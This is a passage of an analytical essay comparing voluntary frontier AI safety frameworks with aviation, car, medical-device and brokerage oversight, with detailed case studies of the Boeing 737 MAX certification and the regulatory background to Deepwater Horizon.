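# Boeing, Therac-25 and Deepwater Horizon as warnings for voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

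## Who vouches for safety: certification, delegation and voluntary commitments

Frontier AI safety frameworks are policies in which developers of the most capable AI models set out which severe risks they test for, at what level of capability they add safeguards, and when they would hold a model back. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and each company judges its own models against its own framework. Aircraft, cars and medical devices instead reach the public through varying combinations of law, government inspection and the manufacturer's own testing. Some of these arrangements have failed badly, and the debate over AI frameworks draws heavily on those failures.

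Critics argue that companies under commercial pressure are poor judges of their own products, and that people have died when outsiders relied on those companies' judgment. The accidents they cite include the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people; the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987; and the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed eleven workers. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, discuss the 737 MAX alongside the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In all three they find the normalisation of deviance, the process by which breaches of a safety norm come to seem normal because no disaster follows. They think AI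 developers are vulnerable to the same process, since the organisations that define, run and enforce the safety tests are the ones whose releases the tests should constrain. They acknowledge that a company's revisions of its safety policy could reflect either decay or learning.

"Judging one's own product" covers several quite different legal arrangements, and their differences determine how far an accident under one is relevant to another.

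### The terms

Assurance, the broadest term, is the work of producing and checking evidence that a product is safe enough to use. A brake engineer who runs a stopping test is doing assurance, and so is an inspector who repeats the test. Neither needs legal authority to do this.

Certification is narrower. It is a formal finding, by a body with authority to refuse, that a product meets set requirements. The standard example is the type certificate, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives to an approved aircraft design. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44704*, the FAA issues one when it finds proper design, proper manufacture, proper performance and compliance with its minimum standards. It can run tests itself or require the applicant to run them. The applicant does much of the work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it must show compliance with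 every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and provide a statement certifying that it has complied. The maker therefore still vouches for its product in writing, but to a body that can refuse approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes rules for frontier AI modelled on the FAA's, uses the term "approval regulation" for the wider regime, in which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments.

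In delegated certification, the regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff make some of these findings on its behalf. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44702* allows the FAA to delegate to a qualified private person the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate. In 2020, Congress added a restriction on delegation for critical design features. The FAA can reconsider any finding on its own initiative, must change or reverse any it decides are unreasonable or unwarranted, and can withdraw the delegation at any time.

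The FAA delegates authority to whole companies, including Boeing, through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. In an example from the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, an aircraft manufacturer with an ODA may approve design changes to its own products while a team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the work. The manufacturer pays the people who make these decisions, but according to an archived FAA page from 2008, they "act as surrogates for FAA".

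The usual defence of delegation is that agencies have few engineers and it lets them use industry's expertise for the public. Brookings, in *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, accepts this and adds that delegation is more common than most people realise. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, has handed parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees. Brookings expects trouble where a company gains by withholding information from the regulator, where the agency lacks the staff or knowledge to follow the work, and where the company has political influence over the agency. These conditions can vary from one delegation to the next, which is a reason to examine the particular arrangement before condemning the whole practice.

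Under self-declaration, the maker declares that its product meets a binding standard, and nobody approves the product before it is sold. American car safety works this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which by statute must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. They set minimum performance for whole vehicles and for parts such as seat belts, tyres and brake hoses, and they specify in general terms the tests that show compliance. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) tells carmakers that the agency does not certify vehicles. The manufacturer certifies each vehicle, exercising "reasonable care", and attaches a permanent label, normally by the driver's door, stating that the vehicle conforms.

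NHTSA gets involved afterwards. Its compliance office randomly tests new vehicles and equipment, according to the agency's description. Carmakers that sell at least 5,000 vehicles of a category a year send NHTSA quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, consumer complaints and warranty claims. A manufacturer that concludes that a vehicle breaches a standard or has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, then tell owners and provide a remedy, usually free. If the manufacturer does not reach that conclusion, NHTSA can do so and order a recall.

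Carmakers can also be fined, in addition to bearing the cost of a recall. *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the federal regulations), sets a maximum fine of $27,874 per violation, counts each vehicle as a separate violation, and caps the total for a related series of violations at $139,356,994. A carmaker reaches that cap at about 5,000 vehicles, so for a popular model, the cost of the recall may well worry the company more than the fine.

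In third-party certification, an organisation that is neither the maker nor the regulator judges whether a product meets safety requirements. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices above the lowest risk class, and a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell such a device without a certificate from one. National authorities designate and monitor the notified bodies. The manufacturer chooses which notified body to use and pays it.

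A third-party audit looks similar, but the auditor may only examine and report, leaving the decision to someone else. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for audits in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify AI developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. Current practice falls well short of this. Developers that allow outside assessments typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

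A self-regulatory body is an organisation, run or funded by an industry, that sets rules for its members and checks that they comply. The main one for American brokerage firms is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded largely by its members' fees. But federal law generally requires firms that trade securities with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves most changes to its rules.

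The last of these is the voluntary commitment, a promise to do something that no law requires. Such a promise can be detailed and public, and the company may keep it carefully, but no outsider has the power to make the company keep it or to stop the company from rewriting it.

### What a frontier AI framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks.

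A framework starts from a set of risk domains, which vary by company. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's deals mostly with more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

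For each domain, the developer outlines a threat model, meaning a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. It then sets a capability threshold, which is what the AI model would have to be able to do to make that path possible. Nine of the twelve frameworks have such thresholds. In the version METR compared, Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy such weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them.

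Most thresholds are likewise described in words. Microsoft argues that thresholds should be qualitative because the science is young and the wording has to cover different models. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks.

The developer then runs evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after it, and compares the results with the threshold. Seven frameworks also state an intention to draw out the model's full capabilities, because a weaker test would understate what a determined user could get from the model. If the model crosses or comes near a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Eleven frameworks include measures to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. All twelve include deployment measures, such as restrictions on who may use the model and for what.

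Fewer frameworks set conditions for stopping work. Nine say when the company would stop a planned deployment, and eight say when it would stop development. Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Both promises depend on the company's own judgement. An internal group at OpenAI reviews and approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and at Amazon the development team applies the safeguards. All twelve frameworks provide for some accountability, in some cases including outside oversight, and for their own revision. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the statute lets them choose the thresholds.

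### Six questions

Six questions distinguish these arrangements more reliably than their names do: who writes the requirement, who decides whether a product meets it, who can refuse release, who must be told about later changes, who pays the assessor, and what happens after a breach.

The question about changes is easy to overlook, but it matters because the product in use often differs slightly from the one that was assessed. Aviation has detailed rules for this. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and treats nearly everything else as major. For a major change, the applicant must supply data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply, and explain to the FAA how it has shown this. If the assumptions behind the original certification no longer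 hold, the change counts as significant, and the applicant generally has to meet the current rules rather than the older ones.

Makers of large airliners must also tell the FAA about any new information, or any change in design or analysis, that would materially alter what they have told it about safety-critical systems. Under the U.S. Code, knowingly failing to do so can bring a penalty of up to $1,000,000 per violation. A reporting requirement like this would be hard to maintain for software that its maker updates continually. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

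The table shows the answers to the six questions for five arrangements. FINRA supervises firms and the people who work for them, so "release" in its column means permission to do business.

| | Aircraft: FAA certification | US cars: self-declaration | Medical devices: EU notified bodies | US brokers: FINRA | Typical frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirement? | The FAA, with special conditions for novel designs | NHTSA | EU legislators; standards bodies supply technical detail | FINRA; the SEC approves most rule changes | The developer |
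| Who finds that it is met? | The FAA, or the maker's staff acting for it | The manufacturer; NHTSA tests samples | A notified body; the manufacturer alone for most lowest-risk devices | FINRA's examiners | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who can refuse release? | The FAA | Nobody before sale; NHTSA can order a recall later | The notified body, by withholding its certificate | FINRA, by denying membership | The developer's own leadership |
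| Who must hear of later changes? | The FAA, which must approve major ones | NHTSA, if the maker finds a defect or a breach of a standard | The notified body, for substantial changes | FINRA, for material changes in ownership or business | Whomever the framework names; no outside approval |
| Who pays the assessor? | The government pays FAA staff; the maker pays its delegated staff | The maker pays for its own tests, the government for NHTSA's | The manufacturer | Member firms, through fees | The developer pays its own evaluators; terms with outsiders vary |
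| What follows a breach? | Refusal or loss of the certificate; civil penalties | Recall at the maker's expense; civil penalties | Loss of the certificate; national authorities can order the device off the market | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Whatever the developer decides, unless a statute applies |

Payment does little to distinguish the arrangements. In every column, including those that few people regard as scandalous, the company under scrutiny pays for some or all of the checking. Company money may still corrupt an assessor, which is why Brundage and colleagues want new payment models for AI audits, but a critic cannot base the case against AI frameworks on payment alone.

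Cars, like AI, need no approval before sale, but the AI column differs from all the others in its first row. In every other column, someone other than the individual company helps write the rule, and someone other than the company can penalize violations.

### What "self-certification" hides

Much of the argument about AI frameworks relies on the term "self-certification", but people disagree about what it covers. NHTSA applies it, in quotation marks, to carmakers. The American Automotive Policy Council, a trade group for US carmakers, objects that the label is "often misleadingly" attached to their system, in which governments set the rules and test vehicles after sale. The FAA says it "has never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". Barkett and colleagues nonetheless describe the FAA's system as a "self-certification regime" and find the same "self-certification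 dynamic" in AI developers' policies.

The FAA has the stronger legal argument, because a Boeing engineer who makes a delegated finding exercises the FAA's authority, and the FAA can take that authority back. Critics reply that the power to reverse findings protects nobody if the agency lacks the people or the will to use it. Only the record of particular cases can settle that claim about practice. But the dispute over Boeing is about how well a regulator supervised the staff who acted in its name, whereas a frontier AI framework, taken by itself, gives no regulator anything to supervise.

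Suppose a carmaker declares that its seat belts meet the federal standard for seat belt assemblies. It may have run every test itself, and no official has looked at the results. But NHTSA wrote the standard, in objective terms, and the carmaker cannot weaken it after a bad test. Anyone with the right laboratory can run the same procedure on a belt from the same production line. If the belt fails, the company has broken federal law, even if it believed the belt complied, and it has to pay for the recall.

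An AI developer that declares its new model below its threshold for biological weapons is making the same form of claim as the carmaker. But the developer may have chosen the threshold, decided what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice, designed the test and read the results, and it may be free to change the threshold before the next model. An outsider who disagrees may have no agreed procedure to repeat and no access to the version of the model that the developer tested. Where California's statute applies, a developer that ignores its published framework can now break the law, but the state is still enforcing a threshold that the developer chose.

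## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification findings made by the manufacturer's staff

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, after delegating most of the certification plans to Boeing's ODA. The delegated work eventually included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In two crashes that together killed 346 people, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor. Critics of delegation treat the MAX as their clearest case. The official investigations give them a good deal of support, but also describe errors that FAA engineers might well have made themselves.

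### How Boeing staff came to sign for the FAA

Boeing applied for an amended type certificate for the MAX in January 2012, according to a timeline from the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits the FAA. This type of certificate covers a new variant of an approved aircraft, here the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing and the FAA then negotiated which rules, and which editions of them, the MAX had to meet. They recorded open questions in issue papers and had to close all of them before the FAA could grant the certificate.

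Boeing also drew up certification plans, which set out how it would show that each part of the design complied. The FAA decides which plans to keep and which to delegate to the ODA. It commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review from specialists on its own staff and at NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA delegated about 40% of the plans at the start and more as the work went on. For the delegated plans, Boeing's staff approved both the method of proving compliance and the proof. The report noted that the FAA does not appear to let many other companies accept their own plans.

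When the FAA delegates an item, Boeing's design engineers prepare the evidence. A "unit member", a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA, checks the evidence against the rule and makes the finding on an FAA form. When the FAA retains an item, an engineer in its Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office makes the finding, sometimes on a unit member's recommendation. The office also audits the ODA.

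Unit members worked for Boeing, and a Boeing vice president headed the ODA. A unit member with a difficult question had to try to settle it inside the ODA first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical matters, and only to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. The unit member then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought these arrangements might keep concerns from reaching the FAA.

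Under the system that the ODA replaced, FAA advisers supervised individual engineers at the manufacturers and spoke to them directly. The *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation describes a move from that supervision to "systems oversight" of the company's organisation. The committee's Democratic staff based the report on the accounts of seven named whistleblowers from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker GE. One of them, Richard Kucera of GE, had to both prepare engines for conformity tests and conduct those tests for the FAA.

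A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the structure of Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) did not ensure adequate independence. The auditors also found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing the ODA.

### How much Boeing approved

By 2018, Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work, according to an unnamed FAA official cited in a July 2019 *New York Times* article. Commentators often repeat this figure, but it describes Boeing as a whole, a year after the FAA certified the first MAX. "Work" could also mean plans, documents or individual findings, which would give different percentages.

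By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, according to the inspector general's 2021 audit, as reported in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated plans included those for flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS.

Even this figure is a poor measure of risk, because a plan for cabin fittings and a plan for flight controls each count as one. An agency that kept 13% of the plans could still have kept those for the most dangerous parts of the aircraft. The FAA's decision about MCAS is more informative about the MAX than either percentage. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too.

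### MCAS through certification

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, and they sit in a different position relative to the wing, which made the nose tend to rise in certain manoeuvres. Boeing was originally concerned about the wind-up turn, a high-speed turn that the pilot steadily tightens, because the aircraft risked failing the federal handling rules in it. MCAS dealt with this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, so that the control column felt heavier. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because the company already had a version on a military tanker based on its 767.

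In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser automatically. The minutes recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a unit member concurred, and that it had no evidence that this person told the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

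#### The hazard rating

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. A hazardous failure may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in the extreme region at the time:

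P(failure) × P(extreme region) ≤ 10⁻⁷

It assumed the second probability was 10⁻³, which left 10⁻⁴ for MCAS itself, so the system could fail once in ten thousand flight hours and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard industry approach. In its view, the FAA guidance gave the 10⁻³ figure for choosing which flight tests to run, and the figure should not have been used in the failure calculation.

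In the ratings, Boeing also assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome.

The four-second response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting the figure. It traced the three-second reaction time included in that figure to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected the event.

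Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing also recognised in its hazard assessments that such a slow response could be catastrophic. At least four unit members knew of the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee calls the silence inexcusable but acknowledges that no rule required Boeing to disclose the result.

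#### More authority, and one sensor

During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's general manager and chief engineer approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the software had to move the stabiliser further, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time compared with about 0.6 before. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation now took about nine seconds, more than twice the time Boeing allowed for a pilot's response.

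Boeing did not update its safety assessment when Revision D of the software requirements added low-speed values. The assessment still covered Revision C, which contained only high-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. It also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's balance after each.

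MCAS activated based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX has a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them, so it had no second reading to compare. Its authority was also not limited enough to contain the damage from a false reading. In December 2015 a unit member asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a unit member raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, the combination that later occurred in both crashes. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the unit member did not inform the FAA.

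One of Boeing's internal analyses might have caught the problem. It covered combinations of failures across the whole aircraft, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it included only the worst combination, with one sensor not working and the other giving false readings. Boeing already rated that case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, the analysis never covered the simpler failure, in which one sensor gives false readings and the other works normally.

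#### What the FAA knew

AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), a trade-press article, reports the inspector general's finding that Boeing submitted no certification documents on its changes to MCAS, including a large increase in the system's power to lower the nose. Courthouse News, reporting on the same findings, adds that government staff involved in flight testing heard of the changes but the engineers responsible for certification did not, so the FAA's own offices also failed to share what they knew.

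The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the description of MCAS was scattered across several of the documents that reached the certification engineers, many of which were revisions of paperwork for the older 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, without the assumptions behind it, and received it too late to influence the design.

Pilots knew even less about MCAS. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

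### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor that gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cut-out switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

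The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it amid a confusing series of alarms. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser to their flight manuals, but let the aircraft keep flying. In an analysis the following month, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

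Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with no known technical faults. Its left sensor soon began to give false readings, MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes of takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Poor maintenance probably contributed to the first crash. A Florida repair firm had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the firm's certificate. The mechanic who fitted the sensor supplied photographs of the repair that showed a different aircraft. But sensors can fail even on well-maintained aircraft, and designers are supposed to plan for that. Some commentators also blamed the pilots, although both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

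### The pressure on Boeing's staff

Boeing was racing to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which had new engines. Managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to the electronics have broken anything. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to let their existing 737 pilots fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive and takes pilots off their routes. Under its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to discount each MAX by $1 million if the FAA required such training.

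This aim affected engineering decisions. In 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading, like the 787's, so that pilots could check the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and the chance that it would lead to simulator training. The FAA later worried that the many small differences between the old and new 737s might together require more training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent from its earlier variants for adding up the differences and that FAA guidance did not require it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA accepted this in January 2016.

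FAA rules require a company to let its unit members do their work without "undue pressure", which means interference by managers or others in the company. In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its unit members. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the survey from a whistleblower.

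The survey measured perceptions across Boeing and does not show that pressure changed any finding on MCAS. But the FAA's oversight office interviewed unit members itself, reached a conclusion similar to the survey's, and required Boeing to take corrective action. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on the MAX programme, and suggested conflicting priorities as a cause.

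The whistleblowers who spoke to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation described the same pressures. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the MAX factory, said production staff faced "relentless" schedule pressure. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, said the company took a "slice and dice" approach to certification that kept MCAS from proper scrutiny. He also said it hid or withheld flaws in the older crew-alerting system from the FAA. The seven whistleblowers are not a representative sample, since they came forward with complaints, but the technical review's finding of fragmented documents supports Ewbank's account of MCAS.

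### What delegation caused

The FAA delegated assessment of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing's staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations had not been written to address. The team thought that FAA specialists who understood this would likely have demanded an issue paper, and that work on the paper would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. This expert judgement about what people would have done assumes that the specialists would have had the full details of MCAS. The team also held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately engaged.

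Even if the FAA had retained every certification plan, a conscientious FAA engineer could have followed the rules and approved MCAS on the documents Boeing submitted. The safety assessment described an earlier, weaker version of the system. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds would have looked normal because it came from the FAA's own guidance. The rules for new variants directed attention to changed parts and the parts those changes affected. That left out the angle-of-attack sensors, which Boeing had not changed and which supplied data to MCAS but were not affected by it.

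The record gives this argument some support. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee had made a similar point in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), adding that the FAA and Boeing must re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The committee's Democratic staff saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulatory system was broken. Both sides therefore find fault with the rules, which would have applied whoever made the findings.

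Boeing also kept pilots from learning about MCAS without using the ODA. The FAA's own Flight Standardization Board evaluated the training that MAX pilots would need, and FAA officials approved the removal of MCAS from the manual. Boeing concealed the redesign from them. Any regulator depends to some extent on the manufacturer to describe the product accurately.

The harm was more specific to delegation when unit members knew something that the FAA did not. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances on the MAX in which someone whose job was to represent the FAA had information that would have helped the agency: the 2013 plan to play down MCAS, the ten-second simulator test, the concerns raised in 2016, and a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors that Boeing knew did not work when it delivered the planes. Under the earlier system, the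 unit member with concerns in 2016 would have had an FAA adviser to talk to. The committee concedes that not telling the FAA broke no rule or guidance in some of these instances, which suggests that the ODA's rules required too little of the people who signed for the FAA.

The FAA's shortage of staff is harder to classify. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA's Boeing oversight office had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some had little experience. In February 2021 the inspector general still found only 25 engineers and technical project managers in the office, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. An office that small could not have certified the MAX by itself, which is the usual reason for delegating.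 But the House committee's staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing, so the shortage may be partly a result of delegation as well as a reason for it.

Some failures had little to do with who made the findings, because FAA managers did not act on what the agency's own experts told them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists on lightning protection for the 787, and it describes the FAA's conduct as regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. In the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's whistleblower report, the former FAA engineer Michael Collins describes a colleague who warned managers that the 787's lithium-ion battery needed a fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the 787 without one. After battery fires, it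 grounded the aircraft and then required a steel box like the one the engineer had proposed.

The second MAX crash is further evidence of the same weakness, since by then the FAA knew what MCAS could do and had its own estimate of the danger. Even after that crash, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, according to an investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee under its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker.

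## Deepwater Horizon: a regulator that also raised revenue

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well under the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded. Eleven crew members died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, had issued the permits. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds, so delaying a well meant delaying the government's revenue from it.

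A regulator has a conflict of duties when it also has another job that strict regulation would make harder. This conflict comes from the duties the agency is assigned, so it exists however its staff behave. Regulatory capture concerns how officials behave, and it can happen even at an agency whose only duty is safety. An inspector who is committed to safety and has no other duties may still miss a fault for lack of expertise. Any of these problems can lead to the same lenient permit, which makes them hard to tell apart afterwards, but they need different remedies. Splitting an agency in two may remove a conflict of duties, for example, but it doesn't give inspectors the expertise to assess a well's cement.

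### An agency with three jobs

Interior Secretary James Watt combined revenue collection and oversight in one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), in 1982. By 2010 the MMS administered more than 40 million acres of offshore leases and collected about $13 billion a year, according to a case study by the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy and Security (2021). That was 95% of the revenue the Interior Department collected. Most of it went to the Treasury and other public funds, so the agency did not depend on royalties for its budget, but presidents and members of Congress had reason to care how much it collected.

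President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the disaster, and it published its main report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011. According to the accompanying *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the Commission found that the MMS had a built-in financial incentive to promote drilling, in tension with its duty to make drilling safe. The Commission also found that the agency lacked resources, technical training and experience in petroleum engineering.

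In 2010 about 55 inspectors covered roughly 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf. The New Orleans District office, which supervised Macondo, had one drilling engineer to review several hundred permits a year. *A New Horizon* (2010), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, drew on interviews with more than 140 employees. It found that applications to modify wells in that district rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, probably because companies were plugging wells that hurricanes might damage. The Gulf's permit staff stayed about the same size. Of the 3,370 drilling permits that the Gulf region approved since 2005, 20% included at least one "departure", or permission to deviate from a rule. The investigators warned that tired engineers under pressure from operators were more likely to make mistakes, but they found no evidence that overwork had led to an improper approval.

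The MMS took many of its technical rules from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes standards for the oil industry and also lobbies for it. Two weeks after the blowout, the agency completed a rule on controlling the undersea pressures that threaten deepwater drilling. It had not written the rule itself, as Eilperin and Higham (2010), in *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure*, reported for the *Washington Post*, and it had done the same dozens of times before. The agency could also be slow to get a standard this way. In August 2000 it took its concerns about uncontrolled flows around the outside of well casings to an API working group, which developed two recommended practices in response. The one on isolating these flows dates from May 2010. (At Macondo the oil and gas appear to have come up the inside of the casing.)

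The regulator had good reason to borrow the industry's standards, because industry engineers knew more about deepwater wells than the government did. But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the American Petroleum Institute's (API) safety standards had become a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could meet. The Commission also thought that API's lobbying made it less reliable at writing standards.

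The agency was slowest to regulate safety management. A safety-management programme commits a company to analysing hazards before work begins and reassessing them when plans change. The MMS first considered requiring such programmes in 1991. API then wrote a voluntary version, Recommended Practice 75, and the agency only encouraged companies to adopt it. In 2009 the agency proposed making parts of the programme compulsory. BP objected that September, arguing that the industry's safety record showed the voluntary programmes were working. The agency had still not issued a final rule when the Macondo well blew out seven months later. In October 2010 the MMS, by then renamed BOEMRE, made all of Recommended Practice 75 mandatory (BOEMRE, 2010).

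### What the agency approved and what it never saw

By April 2010 the Macondo well was at least 38 days behind schedule and had cost more than $142 million, against an original estimate of $96 million. BP was preparing to seal it and move the rig away, a step called temporary abandonment. On 16 April it asked the MMS for permission to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, although the regulations allowed no more than 1,000 feet. BP gave its reasons in 40 words, and the agency agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official who approved the request told the chief counsel's team that BP had said it needed the depth to install a lockdown sleeve, a fitting that holds the casing down at the wellhead. He admitted he had no training or expertise in lockdown sleeves.

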